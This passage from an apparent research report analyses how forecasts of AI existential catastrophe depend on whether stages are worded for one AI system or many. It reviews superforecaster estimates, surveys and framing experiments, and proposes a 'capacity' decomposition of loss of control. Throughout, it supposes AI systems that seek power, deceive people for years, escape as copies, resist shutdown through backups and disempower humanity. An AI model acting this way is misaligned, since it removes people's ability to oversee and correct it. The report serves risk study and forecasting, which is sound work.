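Asked whether "the AI" will cause a catastrophe, this forecaster may picture the unipolar world and answer 40 percent. That is the right answer for worlds in which one system dominates, but it is more than double the forecaster's overall estimate of 19 percent. A very literal forecaster with the same beliefs might instead answer 12 percent, the chance that the world is unipolar and the dominant system causes a catastrophe. Experiments could show which of these answers people actually give.

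The gap between 40 and 19 percent is the chance of a multipolar world times the difference between the two risks, or 0.7 × 30 = 21 points. The gap is zero if the world is certain to be unipolar or if both kinds of world are equally dangerous. It changes sign for someone who thinks many agents are worse. If that person puts the risk at 10 percent in a unipolar world and 40 percent in a multipolar one, the total risk is 31 percent, but stages worded for a single agent would elicit an estimate of 10 percent.

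A forecaster who considers both kinds of world can still go wrong when the risk has more than one stage, because passing a stage is evidence about which kind of world it is. Suppose the 40 percent risk in unipolar worlds comes from stages of 80 and 50 percent, and the 10 percent risk in multipolar worlds from stages of 50 and 20 percent. The overall probability of the first stage is 59 percent. Worlds that pass it are unipolar 41 percent of the time, up from 30, so the second stage should have a probability of about 32 percent, which gives the same 19 percent total as before. A forecaster who still used 30 percent as the chance of a unipolar world would put the second stage at 29 percent and the total at 17 percent.

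In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, Grossi (2025) argues that state-space uncertainty affects any estimate from a layered model. In decision theory, this term means doubt about whether a list of possible situations is complete. Hidden conditioning is easier to correct because the forecaster already knows about the situation that the wording leaves out and has a view about how dangerous it is.

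### Carlsmith's stages 4 and 5 in the singular

A singular version of stage 4 might be the claim that the leading APS system will seek power in misaligned ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Stage 5 would then be the claim that this system's power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.

Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four stages multiply to 19.8 percent, so the total risk is 19.8 percent times the figures for these two stages. The first row of the table uses his figures. The other rows combine the chance that the leading system fails, as calculated above, with illustrative figures for stage 5.

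| Wording and beliefs | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's plural wording | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Singular, systems always fail together | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Singular, and no other system can resist the leader | 65% | 80% | 10.3% |
| Singular, five systems that fail together half the time | 39% | 40% | 3.1% |
| Singular, five independent systems | 19% | 40% | 1.5% |
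| Singular, a hundred independent systems | 1% | 40% | 0.1% |

The total falls in the last three rows because, under the singular wording, a world counts as safe when the leading system behaves, even if another one doesn't. With five independent systems, even a figure of 100 percent for stage 5 would give a total of only 3.7 percent, too low to make up the difference.

Some beliefs would raise the singular figures. The leading system might be more likely to fail than the rest, perhaps because its developer got ahead by skipping safety work. A trillion dollars of damage by one system is also more alarming than the same damage by a thousand, because it shows that one system already has a great deal of power, which is a reason to raise stage 5. But the leading developer might be the most careful one, which would lower stage 4, or its system might need allies to finish a takeover, which would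 lower stage 5.

A milder rewording would replace "the leading APS system" with "at least one APS system, acting alone". If one system's failure is enough for a trillion dollars of damage, stage 4 stays at 65 percent and only stage 5 changes, because it no longer counts takeovers by several systems. The total would then be 4.6 percent, slightly below the original 5.1, for a forecaster who attributes 36 of the 40 points at stage 5 to a single winner, and 0.5 percent for one who attributes 4 of them to a single winner.

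## What is known about how forecasters respond to wording

No published experiment appears to have changed only the number of AI agents in a forecast and measured the effect on people's estimates. Researchers have changed other features of questions, such as which possibilities a question names, and this has sometimes changed the answers a lot. Forecasters have estimated the probabilities of Carlsmith's stages, but they all saw the same wording. Their estimates therefore show where they disagree with him, but not how they would have answered if the questions had said "the AI".

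### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's stages

In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected estimates of Carlsmith's six stages from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. They worked alone at first, then challenged each other on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. Everyone gave final answers in May 2023. The table shows the medians.

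| Stage | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
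| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

By the end, the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three stages and much lower ones for the last three. The largest relative gap is at stage 5, where his estimate is 40 percent and theirs is 5 percent. His estimates for stages 4 and 6 are about two and a half times theirs. Replacing only his stage 5 estimate with theirs would lower his overall forecast from 5.1 to 0.6 percent.

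Stages 4 and 5 are also where the number of agents matters most, so assumptions about that number might explain the gap. The superforecasters may have pictured one rogue system that the rest of the world could contain. They could equally have pictured many systems keeping each other in check, or expected governments to react in time. None of the forecasting questions covered how many systems they had in mind, so we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

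### What the reviewers pictured

Reviews of Carlsmith's report give a few clues about how forecasters respond to wording. In his review, Aschenbrenner wrote that arguments for a takeover by a much smarter system "tend to implicitly presuppose a unipolar AI". Carlsmith replied that his main concern didn't depend on a unipolar AI.

Aschenbrenner had read Carlsmith's plural wording, but in places he still pictured one system. To show why he found long-term deception implausible, he described an AI that seems harmless for years, gains control of the armed forces, and then announces that it was fooling everyone. Carlsmith answered that he wasn't imagining a single AI that wins over the whole world. When Aschenbrenner considered many systems, he thought they would have to collaborate on the deception from the start. Carlsmith instead expected that if many systems were misaligned, many of them would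 deceive people without a common plan.

Despite the plural wording, one careful reader still thought mainly of a lone AI or a conspiracy, and gave less weight to many separate failures. This evidence comes from only one reader.

Carlsmith asked Nate Soares whether he mainly expected a single AI system that could kill everyone fairly easily, despite other people's defences. According to the summary in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares thought a decisive strategic advantage would pretty clearly be available to a system with good enough cognition. This suggests that he expected a single system, but the summary isn't explicit about the number.

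Three other reviews emphasise many systems or many developers, but their estimates for stage 5 differ widely. Aschenbrenner gave 20 percent. Levinstein, who wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs, gave 50 percent. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who worried about the number of developers, gave 80 percent. Because the three also disagree about much else, we can't tell from their estimates whether thinking about many agents tends to raise or lower the figure.

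### Whether a chain of stages lowers the estimate

Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing makes it hard to account for the number of developers, because it leads readers to ask how likely a particular system, or set of systems, is to disempower humanity. He would rather they asked how likely the world is to reach a state in which no developer deploys such a system. That state could be very unlikely even if each developer is fairly careful, and forecasters who consider high probabilities overconfident may underestimate the risk. Lifland's own estimates multiply to 30 percent.

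Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach such a state. Lifland also suggested forecasting good futures in general, but Carlsmith thought this would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse aligned AI.

Soares objects to multiplying probabilities along a chain of stages because someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each stage a figure near 50 percent, so the total depends mostly on the number of stages. This is called the multiple-stage fallacy. At 50 percent each, six stages give about 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent, and Carlsmith's 5 percent is between them. The standard example of the fallacy is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver on Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination. Silver split the path to the nomination into six stages and arrived at about 2 percent.

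Soares argues that the probabilities of later stages should often be very high, because a world that has passed the early stages probably contains something that drives the later ones too. He found that his own off-the-cuff estimates came to 77 percent with three stages but 69 percent with six.

He also points out that multiplying the probabilities of a chain of required conditions can make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely. For example, survival might require at least twenty years to prepare, an easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and work on it competently. With illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions, humanity has only a 22.5 percent chance of surviving. Carlsmith instead listed several ways to survive, any one of which would be enough.

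Carlsmith replied that some forecasted events do require several separate things to happen. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. If a shared cause links the stages, he would make that cause its own stage, while allowing for worlds where the outcome happens without it. He doubted that Soares's three conditions were all necessary for survival, and thought the case for AI catastrophe has at least two separate parts and probably three. But he said he was considering revising stage 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may be closely related to worlds where humans lose power.

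Carlsmith seems right that no number of stages is correct for every argument, but that doesn't show his own later figures were high enough. The dispute also matters for forecasters who try to make a hidden assumption explicit. If they add "one system will dominate" as an extra stage, at 50 percent, they halve the total unless they also estimate the risk in worlds where no system dominates.

The superforecasters' answers may not be a good test of this objection. Their final stated total was about five times the product of their medians for each stage, but in September 2022 their stated total was lower than the product (0.3 percent versus 0.9 percent). The median for each stage can also come from a different person, so the product needn't match anyone's view.

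About a dozen of the 21 superforecasters stated a total roughly equal to the product of their own estimates for the six stages, which suggests that they got it by multiplying. Two stated totals much higher than their products, 5 percent compared with 0.007 percent and 15 percent compared with 0.4 percent. A third stated a lower total, 12 percent compared with 16 percent. The two large gaps are what Soares would predict, but they could also mean that the two forecasters included catastrophes outside the six stages.

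Some people may distrust arguments with many steps, whatever probability each step is given. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the median estimated probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help predict the future. Adding stages about the number of agents might therefore make a forecast less convincing to sceptics, even if every stage were clearer.

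### What happens when surveys change the question

The two groups were much closer when asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including very low human wellbeing, over the next thousand years. The worried group gave a median of 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and what counts as a catastrophe. This isn't a pure wording effect, because the events are different, but it shows that comparing answers to questions that only sound alike can be misleading.

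AI Impacts, a research group, varied the wording more directly in its 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median was 5 percent. Others gave the probability that *human inability to control* future advanced AI systems will cause that outcome, and their median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first.

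*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the same medians from a survey of 2,778 researchers. The doubling probably exaggerates the effect, because many people answer with round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10 percent. The means were much closer, at 16.2 and 19.4 percent.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar pattern among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. A plausible cause made the outcome easier to imagine. A story about one AI escaping its developer might likewise get a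 higher estimate than a vaguer statement about AI systems, even though the story covers fewer cases.

The answer format can affect forecasts even more than what the question describes. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), who ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also surveyed the public. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events. Either the odds format or the examples could have caused the drop. A study testing whether the number of agents in a question changes forecasts would have to keep both the same.

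Another survey asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied, to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible scenarios. In one scenario, "Superintelligence", a single system took over. Two others, taken from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, involved many systems. The remaining options were war, misuse and "other scenarios". The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each named scenario and 20 percent for "other scenarios".

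These researchers clearly weren't all thinking of a single AI system, but the list of scenarios may have influenced their answers. The mean for each named scenario was between 15 and 18 percent, close to the 16.7 percent that an equal split among six options would give. Few individuals split their answers equally, since 77 percent gave at least one scenario 5 percent or less, and every scenario had someone who gave it 70 percent or more. Still, the list had two takeover scenarios with many systems and only one with a single system. If it had divided the single-system scenario into takeovers by a company's AI and by a government's AI, the two together might have received more than the one scenario did.

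### What people overlook and what they add

Experiments on much simpler topics support that suspicion. In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, and asked how often each would be the cause. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. Two more groups saw diagrams without three of the named branches.

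The causes missing from the shortened diagram now belonged under "all other problems". Based on the answers to the full diagram, that branch's share should have risen from 8 percent to 47 percent in one group and 61 percent in the other, but it rose to only 14 and 23 percent. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch into two increased the total share people gave it.

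Edward Hirt and John Castellan (1988) proposed a more charitable explanation, that people may have moved the missing causes to a related branch, for instance by counting a broken starter as a battery problem. The battery's share did rise from 26 to 43 percent in one group, but that would also have happened if people had forgotten about starters.

On either explanation, a forecaster who reads a list of single-AI catastrophes followed by "anything else" will probably underestimate the probability of the last item. Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his stages might be too small for the same reason.

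In *Support theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the percentage of deaths in the United States due to different causes. Students who judged natural causes as a whole gave them 58 percent. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the estimates were 32 percent for the whole and 53 percent for the sum of the parts. The true figures were about 92 percent natural and 8 percent unnatural, so listing the causes separately made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes much less accurate.

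A forecaster might give 40 percent to stage 5 and then estimate its four parts separately, from a takeover by one agent to separate actions over a long period. If the total grew by the same proportion as the students' estimate for natural causes, it would rise to about 50 percent without any new evidence about AI. A forecaster can check for this by estimating the total first and explaining any difference between it and the sum of the parts.

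Detail can also lower estimates. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) put examples inside a single question instead of asking about each part. Typical examples made little difference, and unusual ones lowered the estimate. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" was less likely than death from disease, though the two are the same event. If forecasters find Critch's Production Web far-fetched, mentioning it as an example of a catastrophe caused by many AI systems might lower their estimate of the chance of any such catastrophe.

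### An experiment on the number of agents

A direct test would randomly assign forecasters to two groups, give both the same background reading, and change only whether the stages are worded in the singular or the plural.

| Stage | Singular group | Plural group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By 2070, people will have built an AI system that is better than any human at gaining power. | By 2070, people will have built AI systems that are better than any human at gaining power. |
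| 2 | The system will seek power in ways its designers did not intend. | The systems will seek power in ways their designers did not intend. |
| 3 | The system will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. | The systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. |

Both groups would then answer the same question: how likely is AI to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070, whether through one system or many? Different totals for the two chains wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since the chains can be read as describing different events. But a difference between the groups on the shared question would be a mistake, because random assignment should make their beliefs about AI the same on average.

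A week later, all participants would estimate the chance of a unipolar world and the risk in unipolar and multipolar worlds. They would also report how many systems they had pictured, and how many would have to misbehave for stage 2 to be true. Without that last question, the researchers couldn't distinguish people who think many agents are safer from people who read "the systems" as "all the systems". The other answers would help the researchers detect hidden conditioning, in which a forecaster reports the risk in a unipolar world as if it were the overall risk.

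Forecasters disagree so much that the groups would have to be fairly large. Among the 15 superforecasters who gave an ordinary positive total in September 2022, leaving out two who were far below one in a million, the standard deviation was about 2 on a natural-log scale. This means that a typical estimate was about seven times higher or lower than the middle. With that much variation, the number of people needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, is

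n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / (ln r)²

where r is the ratio between the groups' typical odds. Detecting a doubling would take about 130 people in each group, and detecting a 50 percent increase about 380. Good Judgment's original 21 superforecasters, split in two, could reliably have revealed only about a twelvefold difference. AI Impacts received more than 600 answers to each of its 2023 wordings, so the larger study is feasible. The researchers would have to decide in advance how to treat answers of zero, which have no logarithm.

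The four views about the number of agents predict different results, assuming participants hold the view in question and let the wording guide what they picture.

| View that participants hold | Totals from the stages | Answers a week later |
|---|---|---|
| One system will decide the outcome | About equal | A unipolar world is very likely |
| Only combined power matters | About equal | Similar risk in both kinds of world |
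| Many agents lower the risk | Higher in the singular group | Higher risk in a unipolar world |
| Many agents add routes to catastrophe | Higher in the plural group | Higher risk in a multipolar world |

The averages could also be equal because two opposite effects cancelled out, if half the participants thought many agents were safer and half thought them more dangerous. The researchers could check for this by comparing the wordings separately among people with each belief. They would need about four times as many participants to detect a difference between the two effects as large as the overall effect they had planned for. If that difference were a doubling, they would need roughly 520 participants in each group.

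## A decomposition that does not depend on the number of agents

Forecasters can avoid most disputes about the number of AI agents if they define each stage by how much AI is out of control and what humans lose. Such a decomposition has to meet four requirements.

- Each stage specifies whether it means one AI system, enough of them or all of them.
- The outcome is something humans lose, whoever or whatever gains from it.
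- Catastrophes count even if no AI system seeks power.
- Every probability stays the same when someone counts one AI system as several identical parts.

Official definitions of loss of control already meet some of these. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", in the singular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to "one or more general-purpose AI systems" that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Both definitions describe what people lose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people passively give up control, or in which AI systems gradually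 gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, so its account of loss of control doesn't require an AI that seeks power.

A definition that requires "one or more" systems to be out of control still depends on how systems are counted. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model and one copy escapes. If each copy counts as a system, one system is out of control and the definition applies. But if all the copies together count as a single system, that system is still almost entirely under control. A definition that specified an amount of AI or an amount of damage would not depend on how the copies are counted.

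### The splitting test

A forecaster can check a stage for this problem by describing the same world twice, once with a single AI system and once with that system divided into identical parts. The hardware, the behaviour and the connections between the parts stay the same in both descriptions. If the stage's probability changes, its wording depends on the number of agents.

Suppose one system holds 60 percent of the world's AI capacity and four others hold 10 percent each. Only the large system acts outside human control. Someone else sees the large system as six parts with 10 percent each.

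| Wording of the stage | One system with 60 percent | Six parts with 10 percent each |
|---|---|---|
| A system with over half of AI capacity acts outside human control | True | False |
| The leading system acts outside human control | True | Unclear, because ten systems are tied |
| Most AI systems act outside human control | False (one of five) | True (six of ten) |
| At least one AI system acts outside human control | True | True |
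| Over half of AI capacity acts outside human control | True | True |

The "at least one" wording passes here only because the whole large system is out of control. It would fail if only one part escaped, as the copy did. The last wording passes in both cases because it doesn't mention systems.

A forecaster can choose neutral wording and still make the same mistake in the estimate. Suppose the large system has a 10 percent chance of getting out of control. A forecaster who counts it as six parts, and gives each an independent 10 percent chance, will estimate a 47 percent chance that at least one gets out and a one-in-a-million chance that all six do. But counting the system differently does not change it. Its parts always fail together, so *c* in the common-cause formula is 1, and the chance that all six get out is still 10 percent.

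Most of Carlsmith's stages pass the test. If each of the six parts does $200 billion of damage, the collective damage is $1.2 trillion, so stage 4 is true whether we count one system or six. If stage 4 required a single system to do a trillion dollars of damage, it would be true when we count one system and false when we count six. Stage 5 adds up power across systems and stage 6 is about humanity, so both pass. The definition of an APS system also still applies after a system is divided into identical copies, since each copy can still plan and outperform people.

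Stage 3 compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system. This comparison doesn't depend on how many systems exist, but it does depend slightly on what counts as one. A safe system must not seek power in unintended ways "on any of the inputs" it would encounter, and a larger system encounters more inputs. Suppose each of the six parts has an independent 10 percent chance of receiving an input that makes it seek power. Each part is then safe 90 percent of the time, but the whole is safe only 53 percent of the time. Someone who counts each part as a system will therefore think safe systems are easier to build. Carlsmith could remove this difference by specifying a fixed amount of use, such as a year of work for a million people.

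His stages clearly miss only one of the four requirements, because they leave out catastrophes in which no AI system seeks power.

### Three designs and their costs

A forecaster who wants a neutral decomposition could include separate branches for different numbers of agents, use only totals across all AI systems, or measure how much AI capacity is outside human control.

Branching is the most transparent of these. In the earlier example, a 30 percent chance of a unipolar world, with a risk of 40 percent there and 10 percent in a multipolar world, gave a total risk of 19 percent. But people who use each other's figures have to agree on what counts as unipolar. Suppose the 70 percent chance of a multipolar world consists of a 20 percent chance that rival AI systems settle every dispute by negotiation, in which case the risk is 25 percent, and a 50 percent chance that they don't, in which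 case it is 4 percent. A second forecaster with the same beliefs calls the negotiated worlds unipolar, and so gives a 50 percent chance of a unipolar world, with a risk of 34 percent there and 4 percent elsewhere. The total is still 19 percent. A reader who combined the second forecaster's 50 percent with the first forecaster's two risks would get 25 percent, although both forecasters put the total risk at 19 percent.

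The aggregate design avoids this problem. Its simplest form has one stage, such as "AI systems will together permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070", which passes the splitting test. But as with Carlsmith's stage 5, the answer doesn't show which route to catastrophe the forecaster expects.

The capacity design has several stages, none of which requires counting agents, but AI capacity is hard to measure. Computing power is an obvious proxy because it limits how many copies of a system can run and how fast. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that useful work can also depend on local information, specialised tools and permissions. For example, one percent of the world's AI capacity running power grids could matter more than twenty percent making videos.

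Control is even harder to measure. Regulators could ask companies to switch off their AI systems in a drill and record how much computing power stopped. But a hospital could pass the drill and be unable to treat patients the next day. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect subtle decreases in human control until they have already given up authority. It repeats a call by Kulveit and colleagues for research on the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Until researchers find these thresholds, forecasters have to judge for themselves how much loss of control is too much.

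### The capacity design written out

The version below is original to this report, and nobody has yet used it to make a forecast. Stages 1 and 2 must come true by 2070.

1. AI systems together hold enough capacity to disempower nearly all of humanity, if all of it acted outside human control.
2. Enough of that capacity acts outside human control at the same time, because control fails faster than people restore it.
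3. People, with the help of the AI that still serves them, fail to regain control within ten years.
4. They never regain it.

Capacity here means what AI systems can get done with the computing power, machinery, money and permissions they have. It is outside human control when nobody can, in practice, direct, modify or stop it. "Enough" capacity is an amount that would leave nearly all humans without a meaningful say in their future if control were never restored.

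A commenter on *On first critical tries in AI alignment* asked whether any person or group controls the world today, and suggested that the real risk may be a failure to gain control. That is a fair challenge to any forecast about "losing control of the future", but it does not apply to these stages because they concern control of AI systems, which people mostly have now.

Stage 2 can happen in four ways: through one agent, through a coalition, through agents that act separately, or with no agent that intends to take power. The first three correspond to the kinds of decisive strategic advantage that Carlsmith distinguishes. The last covers a society that depends on systems it can't switch off. How quickly control has to fail depends on how quickly people respond. It might fail in a week if several agents revolt together, or over forty years if institutions hand over one function after another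 and never take any back.

Stages 3 and 4 separate control that is extremely costly to regain from control that is impossible to regain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts both in the same definition, while *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference. Carlsmith gives an example of the first case, an AI with so many backup copies that people could destroy them all only through an extreme step such as shutting down the internet. If people refused to do that for ten years and then changed their minds, stage 3 would be true and stage 4 false. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that failing to recover by some date doesn't show that recovery is impossible.

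In the illustrative forecast below, stage 1 has a probability of 50 percent. The stage 2 column gives the chance of each route if stage 1 happens. The last column is the product of the row's three figures and the 50 percent for stage 1.

| Route | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 6% | 70% | 90% | 1.9% |
| A coalition | 4% | 70% | 90% | 1.3% |
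| Agents acting separately | 5% | 40% | 80% | 0.8% |
| No intending agent | 10% | 40% | 50% | 1.0% |
| All routes | 25% | 52% | 76% | 5.0% |

The 52 and 76 percent are averages across routes, weighted by how likely each route is to reach the stage. A forecaster who considered only AI systems that seek power would leave out the fourth row and report 4 percent.

The stages do not cover some catastrophes. Stage 2 can be true if an automated defence system responds to a false alarm by launching missiles that nobody can recall, because AI capacity has then acted outside human control. But if officers believe the alarm and launch the missiles themselves, stage 2 is false. The stages also exclude catastrophes caused by a dictator whose AI systems obey every order. A forecast of all catastrophes involving AI would need separate estimates for the excluded cases.

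### When splitting changes the world

The probabilities should change if someone actually splits an AI system into parts. Six parts with separate owners and no shared memory may behave very differently from one system that somebody merely counts as six.

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies a similar problem in politics. Suppose three parties have two votes each. If a bill needs all six votes, every party has a veto, and each holds a third of the power. When one party splits into two parties with one vote each, all four have a veto, so the two halves together hold half of the power. If the bill needs only five votes, the same split reduces the party's combined share from a third to a quarter or a sixth, depending on which of two standard measures of power one uses. If it needs four, the split does not change that share.

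The halves have two votes between them in every case. Their measured power changes because the standard measures treat them as separate voters who could vote differently. If they always voted together, they would in effect be a single voter with two votes, and the split would not change their power.

AI systems could work similarly. Suppose a system with 60 percent of the world's AI capacity has a 10 percent chance of getting out of control. A regulator breaks it into six equal parts, each with an independent 10 percent chance of getting out of control. If disempowering humanity takes half of the world's AI capacity, at least five of the six parts have to get out of control, which has a chance of about 1 in 18,000. If a tenth of the capacity is enough, the break-up raises the chance of disempowerment from 10 to 47 percent.

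Splitting a system into parts can also change how much it gets done. If a takeover needs 50 units of capacity, a single system with 60 has enough, but six parts with 10 each have only 48 between them if they lose a fifth of their output to poor coordination. Carlsmith suggests that copies of one system may coordinate and share information much better than groups of humans, so the loss could be small. Sienicki and Sienicki are less sure that parallel copies would coordinate reliably.

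But six separate parts are also harder to switch off. Sienicki and Sienicki note that stopping one copy ends the wider activity only if the others depend on it or people can stop them too. Breaking up the system could therefore lower the probability of stage 2 and raise that of stage 3. A neutral decomposition doesn't determine which effect is larger. It only ensures that the estimate doesn't change just because someone counted the agents differently.

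### Two pathway frameworks

Sienicki and Sienicki's framework, published in October 2026, has no numerical estimates, but it comes close to meeting the requirements. It defines three outcomes by what humans lose: their existence, the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, or any meaningful influence over the future. It also includes routes that begin with misuse, careless organisations or competition between developers, as well as with misaligned AI. The probability of an existential outcome has two parts:

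P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes after a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The last term covers the case where people gradually and permanently lose their influence without any disaster. Much of the "no intending agent" row in the example above would belong in that term.

None of the three outcomes depends on how many AI systems caused it. But the framework assesses autonomous AI by the capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence of a deployed system, which can reintroduce an assumption about the number of systems. A group could have all five properties even if no member did. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend assessing the whole deployment, including its tools, memory and permissions, and they treat control as a property of the wider network. This helps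 a good deal, but someone still has to decide where one deployment ends and another begins.

The later figures in a decomposition can also be misleading on their own, because a safety measure that prevents mostly recoverable catastrophes makes the remaining ones look worse. For example, if people eliminated the "no intending agent" route, the overall figure for stage 3 would rise from 52 to 60 percent and the figure for stage 4 from 76 to 88 percent, even though the total would fall from 5 to 4 percent.

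*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* is closer to the branching design. It classifies six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. One of these, "polarity", records whether a risk involves a single agent or several. The paper then traces an example of each risk from a hazard through an event to the harm, but it assigns no probabilities either.

The classification states the number of agents but ties it to speed, treating sudden loss of control as a single-agent risk and gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk. Two of the seven takeover scenarios compared earlier don't fit. Critch's *Flash economy* is fast but involves many systems, and Kokotajlo's soft takeoff is slow but has one winner. The paper's historical parallel for the single-agent risk is the 1973 coup in Chile, which the armed forces carried out together. Someone could reasonably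 count the Chilean military as one agent or as thousands. A forecaster who used these labels as branches would have to decide which before giving a probability, whereas in the capacity design that decision affects only which row a coup-like takeover goes in.

### Whether neutral wording loses useful detail

A natural objection is that neutral stages are too vague to be useful. A government that wants to reduce the risk needs to know whether to worry about one runaway system, secret cooperation between systems, or its own growing dependence on AI, and "enough AI capacity acts outside human control" does not distinguish between these. People may also find it hard to judge the probability of something so abstract.

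The detail can go in sub-stages, as in the rows of the table. Someone who studies cooperation between AI systems could split the coalition's 4 percent further, into a 20 percent chance that a large enough group can coordinate against humans and a 20 percent chance that it then does. Another forecaster could stop at the 25 percent for stage 2 as a whole. Carlsmith remarks that overly precise premises can artificially narrow the scenarios a forecast covers. Sub-stages avoid this as long as their probabilities add up to the probability of the stage above them and one row covers everything else.

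Forecasters should still estimate stage 2 as a whole before they fill in the rows, as with Carlsmith's stage 5. Some cases, such as a rebellion that other AI systems join halfway through, could still fit in more than one row.

Moving such a case leaves the total unchanged only if the case keeps its own figures for stages 3 and 4. Suppose a forecaster moved 2 of the 5 points for separate agents into the coalition row and applied that row's 70 and 90 percent to them. The total would rise from 5.0 to 5.3 percent, although the forecaster had learned nothing new about AI.
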